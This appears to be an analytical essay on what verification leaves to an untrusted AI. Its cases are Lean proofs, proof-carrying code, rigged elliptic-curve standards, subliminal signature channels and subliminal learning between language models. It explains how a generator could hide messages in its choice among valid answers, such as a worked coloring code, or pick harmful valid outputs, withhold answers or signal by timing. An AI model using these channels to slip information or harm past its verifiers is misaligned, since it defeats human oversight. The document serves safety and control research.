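# The choices left to an untrusted AI after its output passes verification

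## What does a passed check establish?

In computer science, verification means testing an answer against a precisely stated condition. The result depends only on the answer, so people can use a proof, program or design without trusting whoever produced it. This makes verification an attractive way to get useful work from AI systems whose motives nobody can vouch for. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), for example, proposes that AI systems should come with an auditable certificate that their effects stay within a mathematical definition of what is acceptable.

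A passed check can leave almost no doubt that an answer meets the condition, but it leaves open everything the condition doesn't cover. Many different answers usually meet the same condition, and the producer chose which one to give. How much must we still trust the producer to make that choice?

The *generator* is the system that produces the answer, and whose motives are not trusted. The *verifier* is the trusted procedure that accepts or rejects the answer. The *checked property* is the exact condition the verifier tests, and the *specification* is the formal statement of that condition. The *valid set* for a question x is the set of all answers y that the verifier accepts, written V(x, y) = 1. A pass establishes that y belongs to this set. When the set has more than one member, the generator has a *leftover choice* of which member to return, if any.

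### Finding and checking

Verification is useful because checking an answer can be far easier than finding one. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives the example of choosing 100 students out of 400 for a dormitory so that no two of them appear on a list of incompatible pairs. There are more possible selections than atoms in the known universe, but checking a proposed selection requires looking up only 4,950 pairs.

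Problems of this kind make up the class NP. Cook (2022), in the official statement of the P versus NP problem, defines the class using a checking relation R(w, y). A question w has the answer "yes" exactly when some y, not too much longer than w, satisfies R. A computer must be able to test R in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Such a y is called a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that finding certificates is harder in general than checking them, but no one has proved it.

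The word "some" means that the definition depends only on whether the valid set is empty. Any member shows that it is not, so the theory treats all valid certificates as equally good.

A few problems leave the AI nothing to choose. In September 2026 Eric Lu announced that he had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number that is the product of two large primes (*New RSA number factored*). Finding the factors was very hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. A whole number has only one factorization into primes, so once the asker fixes the order of the two factors, there is only one correct answer. Most questions that people would ask an AI system have more than one.

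### How a proof assistant accepts a proof

A formal proof is also a certificate. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq, have a small trusted component, the kernel, that checks every step of the proof. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a "type", and a proof of it is an expression, or "term", of that type.

One proof of the statement "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a proof of "A and B", splits it into its two halves and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel uses fixed rules to work out the function's type, compares that type with the statement the user wrote, and accepts the proof if the two match. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes this comparison as the central step of the procedure; most of the remaining work for a theorem is routine, such as checking that its name is not already in use.

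Hardly anyone writes such terms by hand. Users call tactics, which are programs that search for a proof and assemble the term. Users don't need to trust the tactics, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Rocq's *Core language* describes the same separation of search from checking, which logicians call the de Bruijn criterion. One can believe the proof without worrying about bugs in the search for it. The Lean kernel checks an AI model's proofs in the same way as the output of any other search procedure.

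The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* is more cautious. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends checking them with a tool named comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports the result as inert data and passes it to several independently written kernels. A pass establishes that the submitted statement matches the trusted one, including every definition it depends on, that all the kernels accept the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

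That is a strong result, but it is the same whichever valid proof the AI returned. A function that swaps the two halves, swaps them back and swaps them again also proves "B and A". So does one that proves five unrelated lemmas along the way. There are infinitely many valid proofs, and Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. This rule, known as proof irrelevance, is right as far as the theorem's truth is concerned.

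### Programs from an untrusted producer

What a passed check establishes matters more for programs than for proofs, because people run programs. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University worked on the problem of running untrusted code inside an operating system. An application often runs faster if some of its code sits in the operating system's protected memory, but that code comes from a stranger and can damage the rest of the system. A digital signature only shows who wrote the code, and even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously.

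*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) requires the untrusted producer of a program to prove that it is safe to run. The host publishes a safety policy, and the producer attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. The host then computes a logical formula from the program itself, such that a proof of the formula guarantees safe execution, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula. If the check passes, the program can run at full speed without further supervision. The producer does all the difficult work, so the host needs only a sound policy and a simple, reliable checker.

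The method worked well on small programs. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) tested it on packet filters, short routines that select which incoming network messages to pass to an application. The proof checker was about five pages of C code, and it validated each of four filters in one to three milliseconds. The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones under the standard interpreter of the time.

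Necula and Lee's policy for filters had four rules. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, may jump only forward (so it must eventually stop), and must leave certain processor registers alone. The policy placed no condition on the filter's verdict, so a filter that discards every packet would pass, as would one that discards only the packets from a particular sender. Necula and Lee also left timing and cache behavior out of their model of the processor, so two filters that differ only in those respects count as equally safe.

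The 1997 paper gives an even simpler example, a function meant to add up the numbers in a list. The policy requires the function to follow the host's rules for memory access and return an integer, but not necessarily the right one, so a function that always returns zero would satisfy it. Necula explained in a later textbook chapter on the method that the policy deliberately accepts any value as an integer result.

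Proof-carrying code still protects the host's memory, as intended. But the claim that the method is tamper-proof means only that any alteration is, in Necula's words, "either detected or harmless with respect to the safety policy". The check is not meant to stop an attacker from replacing one valid program with another.

### A chain of 101 countries

The choices that a check leaves to an AI can sometimes be counted. For example, an AI might be asked to color 101 countries in a row, each bordering only the ones beside it, red, green or blue so that neighbors differ. The verifier makes 100 comparisons. The first country can be any of the three colors, and each later country can be either of the two colors not used for the one before it, so there are 3 × 2^100 valid colorings, or about 3.8 × 10^30.

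A choice among N possibilities can carry up to log₂ N bits of information. Here that comes to log₂ 3 + 100, or about 101.6 bits.

This capacity is easy to use. Suppose the generator and a reader share a rule that orders the colors red, green, blue. At each border, the earlier of the two permitted colors stands for 0 and the later for 1. If the first country is red, the bits 1, 0 give blue and then red. The 100 borders hold 100 bits, enough for any message of 21 characters in capital letters and spaces. The reader recovers the message in one pass along the chain, while everyone else sees a correctly colored map. This is an *embedded message*, information carried by the generator's choice among valid answers rather than by what the answer states.

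With only two colors, the same chain has two valid colorings, so the choice between them carries one bit. A third color allows more valid colorings. The extra choice doesn't come from the problem's difficulty, since the chain is easy to color from left to right.

A choice can also do damage directly, without carrying a message to anyone. Suppose the countries are stations on a railway line and the colors are three nights on which to close them for repairs, so that no two neighboring stations may close on the same night. A plan that closes 34, 34 and 33 stations on the three nights passes the check, and so does a plan that closes every other station, 51 in all, on one night. If a generator returned the second plan in order to cripple the line, that would be *harmful selection*, which means using the leftover choice to return a valid answer that does damage the check does not cover.

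The railway could add a rule that at most 34 stations close on any night. That would rule out the crippling plan and, by a standard approximation, about 93 percent of the others. But the room for an embedded message would shrink by less than four bits, to nearly 98. A rule that stops one abuse of the choice can therefore barely limit another.

### What the generator still decides

A generator still has three choices: which valid answer to give, what to send with it, and whether and when to answer.

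Most proofs and programs come with comments, explanations, summaries and suggestions about what to do next, and the verifier usually tests none of these. In Lean, comments never reach the kernel. Lemma names do, but the kernel uses them only as identifiers, so a generator can name a lemma almost anything. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to the answers of AI models and explicitly excludes free-form prose from what its proofs cover. A user can discard such material, but it is often the only part a person can read.

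Silence is harder to deal with, because a verifier can check only the answers it receives. Without a certificate showing that a solution exists, the verifier learns nothing about whether one does. When a generator reports that it found no coloring of a complicated map, it may have searched and failed, or it may have found one and withheld it. It can therefore solve only the problems whose solutions suit it, and every answer it gives will still pass. Delay can also be a signal, since the generator and a reader can agree on what it means for an answer to arrive after one minute instead of two. Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) proposes to take away every freedom except correctness, so it has the result released after exactly ten minutes in every case.

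### Two other ways to go wrong

A wrong specification can look like the problem of leftover choice, but it needs a different remedy. The answer has the property that was checked, but not the one the user wanted. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, as the Lean Language Reference points out, but not that it is the statement anyone intended. Dalrymple and colleagues regard the gap between what people specify and what they intend as one of the central difficulties of AI safety. Their own guarantees hold only relative to a mathematical model of the world, which may also be wrong.

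The other is a verifier with a bug, which can accept an answer that lacks the property altogether. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) recounts that Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, in July 2026, and that both Lean's kernel and a separately written checker accepted it. Each accepted it because of a different bug, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

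A better specification leaves the generator fewer valid answers to choose from, but rarely only one, so leftover choice is not just the first of these failures under another name. Sometimes a valid answer can do harm because the specification should have excluded it. For a host that cares only about its memory, "returns an integer" is the right condition on Necula's function, but it is the wrong one for a customer who wants a total. If the customer corrects it to "returns the sum of the list", the function that always returns zero no longer passes. An unlimited number of programs that compute the sum still do, and they differ in speed and readability.

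From here on, unless a case depends on one of these two failures, we assume that the specification states what its user meant and that the verifier accepts only answers that satisfy it.

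## How much harm can a choice among valid answers do?

Suppose a small fraction ε of the valid answers would do harm that the check doesn't cover. Someone who picks a valid answer at random gets a harmful one with probability ε. An adversarial generator can instead search through many valid answers and return a harmful one if it finds any. The danger depends on both ε and how many answers the generator can search.

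### Searching for a rare harmful answer

Let N be the number of valid answers that the generator can examine. Each is harmless with probability 1 − ε. If the answers are statistically independent, all N are harmless with probability (1 − ε)^N, so the generator finds at least one harmful answer with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

If a random valid answer is harmful with probability ε, a generator that can search N independent candidates finds a harmful one with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. When Nε is much smaller than 1, this is about Nε, so searching a thousand candidates makes harm about a thousand times as likely. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) applies this formula to officials who choose cryptographic standards. If ε is one in a million, a generator that can search 2^20 candidates, slightly more than a million, finds a harmful one about 65 percent of the time.

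A similar limit holds for a choice measured in bits. With b bits of choice, the generator picks from a list of 2^b answers. The probability that the list contains a harmful answer can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for each answer on it, so

probability of harm ≤ 2^b × ε.

This bound doesn't require independence. If harmful answers tend to occur together, the true probability is lower, and if the listed answers are either all harmful or all harmless, that probability is just ε. The bound also applies to the amount of damage, because the worst answer on the list can't do more damage than all the answers combined. The expected damage is therefore at most 2^b times that of a random pick. Each extra bit of choice doubles the bound. If ε is one in a million, keeping the risk below one percent means allowing a choice among at most 10,000 answers, or about 13 bits.

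The bound assumes that each answer on the list has at most an ε chance of being harmful. That is reasonable if the list was drawn up without regard to which answers are harmful, but not if the generator wrote it. A generator can often construct a harmful answer without any search. In the railway example, only one valid plan in 2^50 closes 51 stations on the same night, but a generator can write down such a plan immediately. The bound is therefore useful only where something stops the generator from choosing a harm first and then constructing an answer that causes it. Cryptographers have tried to build such barriers, and have also studied how to get around them.

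### The official who picks the curve

Most encryption on the Internet relies on elliptic curves. Each curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, with arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Points on the curve can be added, and adding a copies of a point P gives aP. This is easy to compute, but on a well-chosen curve no one knows a practical way to recover a from aP. Alice picks a secret number a and sends aP, and Bob picks b and sends bP. Both can then compute abP and use it as an encryption key, while an eavesdropper sees only aP and bP.

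Almost everyone uses one of a few curves published by standards bodies. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) ask what would happen if an attacker chose the curve. The paper is a satire written as advice to a dishonest official named Jerry. Jerry publishes a curve E, a point P and supporting data S, such as evidence of where the curve came from. The public adopts the curve if A(E, P, S) = 1, where A is the public's acceptability test. Jerry is the generator and A is the verifier. Jerry also knows a secret attack that works on a fraction ε of the curves that pass.

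Any sensible test rules out curves that are open to known attacks. Bernstein and colleagues examined a million curves and found that only about 32 met a strict version of the test's main condition. Jerry must therefore try about 2^15 curves to get one candidate, but each candidate is just as likely as before to have the secret weakness.

Nobody can measure ε for an attack that the public hasn't discovered. As a guide, the paper estimates how often known attacks would work on curves not designed to resist them. The practical attacks would work on anywhere from about one curve in 16 to one in 33 million, and one other attack would work on fewer than one in 2^100.

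The researchers demonstrated the search without a real weakness by looking for curves whose coefficients contained a harmless marker, the characters BADA55. Such a curve stands in for one with an equally rare secret weakness.

French and Chinese government agencies published curves in 2011 and 2010, respectively, without explaining how they had chosen them. Jerry's task is easiest if the public checks such curves only for known attacks, because he can start from weak curves and see which ones pass. The researchers started from a coefficient filled with the marker and found an acceptable curve in 78 minutes on a single processor core.

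Under several standards from around 2000, Jerry must also publish a number called a seed, and anyone can check that a hash function turns the seed into the curve's coefficient. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, so Jerry can't start from a weak curve and work back to a seed. The banking standard ANSI X9.62 called such curves "verifiably random".

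But the check shows only that the coefficient is the hash of some seed. Jerry can keep trying seeds until one gives a weak curve, as the cryptographer M. Scott pointed out in 1999. The BADA55 Research Team, which wrote the paper, hashed about 2^50 seeds in two days on 41 graphics cards. The team selected three secure-looking curves whose coefficients begin with BADA55EC, a prefix that occurs by chance in one of every 2^32 hashes.

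### Nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers

One response is to take the seed from a constant such as π or e, which the designer didn't invent. Cryptographers call these nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers. Brainpool, a German consortium, generated its curves this way in 2005. Its procedure takes digits of e as the first seed and counts upward until a seed produces a secure curve.

Jerry can't choose the digits of e, but he can choose the procedure. Bernstein and colleagues listed options that the public would probably accept:

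- 17 constants, including √2 and cos(1), and their reciprocals
- about three ways to read bits from a constant
- ten versions of a hash function
- nine ways to attach a counter
- six input lengths, each with two possible byte orders
- eight ways to derive one coefficient's seed from the other's

Together these give about 2^20 procedures. The marker appears somewhere in a coefficient about once in 2^17 times, so about eight of the procedures should produce it. The researchers found several and wrote one up as if it were a serious proposal. That procedure starts from cos(1), on the grounds that earlier designs had already used e, π and sin(1). It is simpler than Brainpool's procedure. They also published a second curve, derived from e, with the same marker, as evidence that they had chosen the marker before searching rather than picking a striking string from the results.

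The researchers also found that Brainpool's published procedure doesn't produce most of Brainpool's published curves. They saw no sign that anyone had mentioned this in the ten years since publication, so possibly nobody had checked.

A 2014 proposal from Microsoft dropped seeds and took the smallest coefficient that gives a secure curve. People can still argue about what to minimize and under which conditions. The paper counts four security levels, eight prime sizes, eight prime shapes, 24 combinations of curve shape and related requirements, and five smaller choices, which together give 294,912 options. This is a rough count of defensible arguments, and the paper gives no example of a curve manipulated this way.

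The hardest public for Jerry to fool accepts only the fastest secure curve. The paper estimates that this leaves him fewer than 960 options. The formula above gives his chances in each case, assuming independence:

| What the public accepts | Options open to Jerry | Chance of finding a one-in-100,000 weakness | Chance of finding a one-in-a-million weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainpool-style curves | about 2^20 | over 99.9% | 65% |
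| Microsoft-style curves | 294,912 | 95% | 26% |
| Only the fastest curve | under 960 | under 1% | under 0.1% |

The paper estimates what manipulation would cost. It doesn't claim that anyone has sabotaged a curve standard.

### Rigidity

Bernstein and Lange proposed a remedy called rigidity on their website SafeCurves in 2013. The site's page *Rigidity* defines it as a feature of the curve-generation process that limits how many curves the process could have produced. This makes N small, so Jerry succeeds only if one of the few possible curves happens to be weak.

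The site has four grades. The French curve is "trivially manipulatable", because its designers could have published any coefficient they liked. Curves with an unexplained seed are "manipulatable", because their designers could have searched for a suitable seed. The Brainpool curves are "somewhat rigid". In a "fully rigid" process, the designer gives a security or efficiency reason for every choice, as Curve25519's designer did.

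However, reasons for a choice are easy to find. Neves (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, argued that a designer could manipulate even a fully rigid process by inventing a new requirement whenever an unwanted curve came up. Efficiency requirements are especially useful for this, because what counts as efficient is often unclear and keeps changing. Neves concluded that the rules must be fixed in advance, preferably by people other than the curve's designers. Perrin (2014), replying in the same discussion, accepted that some arbitrary choices would remain but thought they amounted to only a few bits. He thought the open question was how tightly efficiency could be defined.

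In *How rigid is rigid enough?*, Gil (2015) counted about 138 reasonable choices for a high-security curve. By the formula above, an attacker with that many choices would have only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of finding a one-in-a-million weakness. But Gil pointed out that cryptographers had once overlooked an important property that only about one curve in 50 has, and 138 choices are enough to select for a property that common. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no proposal that would leave just one possible curve.

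Another idea is to take the seed from public data that nobody can predict or control. One suggestion was a hash of stock prices on a future date. Johannes, in *Safecurves v Brainpool / Rigid v Pseudorandom*, replied that some people might later suspect someone of setting the rule after that date. Bernstein and Lange warned in 2016 that if NIST, the US standards agency, generated curves from Bitcoin data, a later study might show that attackers could have afforded to manipulate it.

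Even perfect rigidity only brings the risk back down to ε. If an unknown attack happens to work on the one curve that the rules select, everyone who uses that curve is exposed, although nobody intended it.

### Where the NIST seeds came from

The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the curves that raised these suspicions, without explaining their seeds. NIST published the curves and seeds in 2000, and the curves now help secure much of the web. The suspicion had some basis, because news reports in 2013 indicated that the NSA had put a back door into a different NIST standard, a random-number generator called Dual EC. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who supplied the curves, recalled that the seeds were hashes of a joking sentence whose exact words he had forgotten.

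The seeds turned out to be based on timestamps, as Anthropic announced in October 2026 in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that they came from a standard random-number generator started with the computer's clock time in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, confirmed this by writing his own version of the program.

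This makes a deliberate search less likely but doesn't rule one out. Bernstein and Lange (2024), in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography*, had already argued that finding Solinas's sentence wouldn't prove his innocence, because a dishonest official could have searched more than a billion plausible sentences. The same applies to clock times, since two years contain about 63 million seconds. If each second gave one candidate, a dishonest official would have had about 26 bits of choice. Valsorda also reports that the reconstructed procedure gives about twice as many valid seeds as appeared in the standards, and nobody knows why. That alone adds little freedom, since a choice between two candidates at most doubles the risk.

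Whether a search could have succeeded depends on ε, and experts disagree about how large it could be. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA would have needed to know of a huge class of weak curves, which other researchers would very probably have discovered by now. Valsorda found this persuasive in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. Bernstein and Lange reply that researchers discover weak curves by studying possible attacks, so a class's size has little effect on whether anyone notices it. They add that most people with the right expertise are busy with other topics. The lack of a known attack after more than 25 years is still evidence that ε is very small or zero, but weaker evidence if few people have been looking.

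Bernstein and Lange also show that ε is easy to underestimate. An attacker can sometimes break a curve that looks secure by using a map called an isogeny to move the problem to a weak curve. With a 256-bit prime, an attacker who can construct about 2^64 weak curves and try about 2^64 seeds has a good chance of linking a seed's curve to a weak one, even though the weak curves make up only about one in 2^192 of all curves. The fraction ε must therefore include every curve that the attacker can break, directly or through such a link. Koblitz and Menezes responded that the computation was almost certainly beyond the NSA in 1997. Bernstein and Lange estimate that completing it within a year would have taken about a tenth of the agency's budget.

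### What harmful selection needs

An untrusted AI can do harm by choosing among valid answers only if some of those answers are harmful, the AI can recognize or construct them, and there is a way for the chosen answer to cause damage.

If no valid answer is harmful, ε is zero and the size of the choice doesn't matter. Bernstein and Lange point out that if every curve that passes the public tests is secure, Jerry can do no harm by choosing among them. Similarly, if a host only needs its own memory protected, no packet filter that passes Necula and Lee's check can harm it.

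If harmful answers exist but the generator can't tell which they are, it can do no better than pick at random, which reduces the risk to ε. If it has partial knowledge, the risk is somewhere in between. Suppose the generator can detect only a warning sign, and one in a thousand answers with that sign is harmful. Then it can't raise the probability of harm above one in a thousand, however many answers it searches. Relying on the generator's ignorance is uncomfortable when it is an AI system that may know more than its users, because they can't list the weaknesses it can recognize.

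Finally, a harmful answer does damage only if someone uses it in a way that allows the harm. A weak curve is harmless if nobody adopts it, or if no one who knows the attack can intercept the traffic. A mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can run the checker and delete the proof unread, so the choice of proof can affect almost nothing. If the mathematician keeps or publishes the proof, a message embedded in it can reach any reader who knows the code.

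## Can checking each answer rule out a hidden message?

It is hard to say what a stricter check should look for to reject every proof that carries a message. Under the code for the 101 countries, every valid coloring, even one picked by rolling dice, decodes to some string of 100 bits. Whether that string is a message depends on how the generator picked the coloring, and the coloring doesn't show that.

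Researchers met this difficulty in the 1980s from two directions, program design and nuclear arms control.

### The refinement paradox

Programmers often start from a loose specification and settle the details later. For example, the specification "set v to any value in the set T" lets the programmer choose the value, so a program that always picks the same member of T satisfies it. Computer scientists call this refinement, which means narrowing what the specification allows without adding anything it forbids.

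Suppose an observer can see v but not a second variable, h, which also takes its values from T. The specification reveals nothing about h. The program "set v to h" is a correct refinement of it because h is in T, but anyone who knows the program and sees v then knows h. This is called the refinement paradox, and Morgan proposes a repair for it in *The Shadow Knows*.

An untrusted generator is in the same situation as the programmer. Its specification is "return any member of the valid set", so if it has a secret number h, it can put the valid answers in some order and return the one in position h.

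Morgan's repair keeps track of what the observer doesn't know. The observer knows the program's text and remembers every value that v has taken. The "shadow" of h, written H, is the set of values that h could still have, given what the observer knows. If the program secretly picks h from 0, 1, 2 and 3, then H is {0, 1, 2, 3}. If it then sets v to 0 when h is even and to 1 when h is odd, H shrinks to {0, 2} or {1, 3}. Setting v to h would shrink H to a single value. Overwriting v with 0 afterward wouldn't enlarge H, because the observer remembers the earlier value.

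Under Morgan's rule, a program refines a specification only if it leaves the observer at least as ignorant. For each outcome of the program, the specification must have an outcome with the same v, the same h and a shadow that the program's shadow contains:

H(specification) ⊆ H(program).

"Set v to h" fails this test unless the observer already knew h.

A rule that forbade every refinement would also keep secrets, so Morgan shows that this rule permits a useful program. In the program, three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the NSA has paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether one of them paid, without revealing who. Each pair flips a coin that the third can't see, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Each cryptographer then adds the two coins he can see to a bit that is 1 if he paid, and announces whether the total is odd. Each coin affects two announcements and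 cancels out, so an odd number of "odd" announcements means that a cryptographer paid.

Morgan also describes a faulty version, in which each cryptographer adds one coin to his bit and subtracts the other. The coins still cancel and the final answer is still right, so ordinary refinement accepts this version. But a cryptographer who paid may have to announce 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which reveals that he paid, because a cryptographer who hadn't paid could not announce 2. Morgan's rule therefore rejects this version.

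Applying the rule means examining the program that chooses the proof. For an AI system, that program is a neural network with billions of parameters, and nobody can yet work out from them everything that its choice of proof would reveal.

### Leaks belong to the whole system

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why testing a program's outputs can't replace examining the program. A trace is the sequence of states a system passes through in one run. A trace property is a set P of permitted traces, and a system whose set of traces is T satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A tester can therefore check a trace property, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", by judging each trace separately.

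A hyperproperty **H** is a set of permitted systems, so T satisfies **H** if T ∈ **H**. Whether one trace is acceptable can depend on which other traces the system has. Keeping a secret is a hyperproperty. So is an average response time of less than a second over all runs, since one slow run is fine if the others are fast enough.

For example, suppose the secret h is 0 or 1, and the system outputs v, also 0 or 1. There are four possible runs, written (h, v). A system that ignores the secret and picks v freely can produce all four. A system that copies the secret produces only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any test of single runs that passes the first system must accept all four pairs, so it passes the second system too. A test strict enough to fail the second system must reject (0, 0) or (1, 1), so it also fails the first, which leaks nothing.

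The same argument applies to any verifier without access to the secret. If the verifier accepts two or more answers to a question, a generator can leak information by choosing between them. It therefore helps to ask questions for which the verifier accepts only one answer, because the content of that answer can't leak anything.

Comparing several runs can help. Observational determinism, a policy that Clarkson and Schneider discuss, requires runs that look the same to the public at the start to keep looking the same, so two runs are enough to expose a violation. The tester asks the same question twice, changing only the secret, and checks whether the answer changes. If it never does, the tester has some evidence that the system doesn't leak, but secrets that nobody tried may still leak. The tester must also know the secret and be able to change it, which is difficult if an AI system learned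 it in training.

Policies that let the system choose freely are harder to test. Generalized noninterference requires that for any two possible runs of a system, there is a third that combines the secret inputs of the first with the public events of the second. Watching the system can't show that the third run is impossible, because it may not have happened yet. Requiring the generator to have no choice at all therefore makes testing much easier.

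### Messages in valid signatures

The arms-control case began in 1978. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a system the United States was considering that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Its messages would carry digital signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States couldn't forge. But a signature could also hide information, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. Knowing where the missiles were could have helped the Soviet Union strike first.

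In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, restated the difficulty as the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners may exchange messages only if a warden can read them. They include authentication data in each message so that the warden can't forge one, and they hide their escape plan in that data. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a one-bit example. The sender has two secret encryption keys, and the warden's key decrypts ciphertext from either one to the same message. The sender uses the first key to signal 0 and the second to signal 1. The warden decrypts the ciphertext, finds the agreed message and concludes that nothing is hidden in it, which Simmons notes is technically true.

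Practical channels use the random numbers that many signature schemes need. In the ElGamal scheme, everyone knows a large prime p, a number g and the signer's public key z = gᵃ mod p, while the signer keeps a secret. To sign a message M, the signer picks a random number t that has no factor in common with p − 1 and computes

r = gᵗ mod p and s = (M − ar)/t mod (p − 1).

A verifier accepts the signature (r, s) if gᴹ = zʳ × rˢ mod p. Each permitted t gives a valid signature on the same message, so the signer can still choose which t to use.

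One way the signer can use it is to make t itself the message, which a reader who also knows a can recover by solving the second equation. This channel carries about as much information as the open message, but a reader who knows a can also forge the signer's signature.

Otherwise, the signer can keep trying values of t until the last few bits of r match the message. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues estimate in *The Newton Channel* that ten bits take about a thousand attempts. In general, b chosen bits take about 2ᵇ attempts, as in the search for curves with a harmless marker, so forty bits would take about a trillion.

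The number of attempts needed limits how much a signer can hide in one signature much more than how much it can hide across many. A signer who hides ten bits in each of 100 signatures can send a 1,000-bit message in only about 100,000 attempts. The limit also applies only to a sender who has to search, and the generator that colors the 101 countries doesn't have to.

Anderson and colleagues point out that nobody can detect the hidden information in any single signature, even in principle, because an innocent signer could have picked the same t by chance. If the prisoners encrypt their message before hiding it, even a long series of signatures can look random.

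The remedies therefore change how the parties produce a signature. In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988), the warden mixes his own random numbers into what the sender transmits. The sender can still convey one bit by misbehaving so that the warden stops the exchange, but the warden notices the misbehavior. Desmedt also warns that a sender can hide information in small timing variations, which need a separate remedy.

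### Numbers that pass on a preference

Language models can pass on information in this way without anyone arranging a code. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the replies made up entirely of numbers in the requested format. They then trained a "student", a copy of the original model that was never given the instruction, on those replies. The student became more likely to say owls when asked for its favorite animal.

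The filter acts as a verifier but leaves the teacher many lists to choose from. There are 10³⁰ ways to write ten numbers of up to three digits, nearly as many as there are valid colorings of the 101 countries, so each list could carry about 100 bits.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 100,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When asked which animal they loved, the students named cats in 42 percent of answers, compared with 8 percent for the original model.

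Whether a student picks up its teacher's preference also depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. A student trained with full fine-tuning, which can adjust all of a model's parameters, named cats only 3 percent of the time. Another named cats 87 percent of the time after training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources and allows only restricted changes. The "rank" measures how much freedom the training has, and this student's was 1, the lowest possible.

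Researchers disagree about how fragile this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it was strongest at middling LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on context. One student model named wolves in about 50 percent of its answers when the prompt opened with the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent without them, compared with 9 percent before training. Nief and colleagues concluded that the channel is fragile. Feng and colleagues reply that the pattern across ranks came from poorly suited training settings. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as rank increased. Full fine-tuning could also transmit the preference, but it needed far more data. These results make "artifact" too dismissive, though the effect's sensitivity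 to context remains.

Traits can also transfer through data other than numbers. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found transfer through Python code and worked solutions to school math problems, after filtering out text that mentioned the trait. Marking each solution right or wrong wouldn't remove a signal that lies in how the teacher model writes correct solutions.

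In one variant, the teacher writes nothing at all. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. For a prompt p and a biasing instruction s, it gives each pair the score

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)],

where π is the probability that the teacher gives to a response. The score measures how far the instruction shifts the teacher toward the preferred response. Training a student on the highest-scoring pairs can pass on the bias, although every pair was already in the collection. The bias comes entirely from which pairs the method selects.

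### How the preference gets across

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A model represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. An instruction to love cats acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to those activations. This makes the model talk about cats, but when the model is asked to write random numbers, it also slightly changes the numbers it writes, in ways specific to that model. A student model learning to imitate the written numbers can do so by acquiring a similar vector, which makes it talk about cats as well.

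Blank and colleagues tested this by removing the vector from the teacher's activations while leaving the instruction in place, and nearly all of the effect disappeared. Adding the vector without the instruction produced the effect. Undoing the change along the corresponding direction in a trained student removed more than half of the acquired preference. For four animals, adding the vector didn't change the model's stated preference, and, as the explanation predicts, none of those preferences passed to a student.

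Another group traced the signal in the text to the rare points in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that the signal is spread widely across a model's internal representation but is simple enough that a small random part of that representation can carry most of it. Both accounts can be true, since a single vector could cause small changes at many points.

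The explanation also suggests why teacher and student usually need the same base model. Another model would represent cats differently, so imitating the numbers wouldn't give it the same vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when both models come from the same original, though Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. A related method that uses ordinary written answers also works across models, but people and AI judges can often find traces of the preference in those answers.

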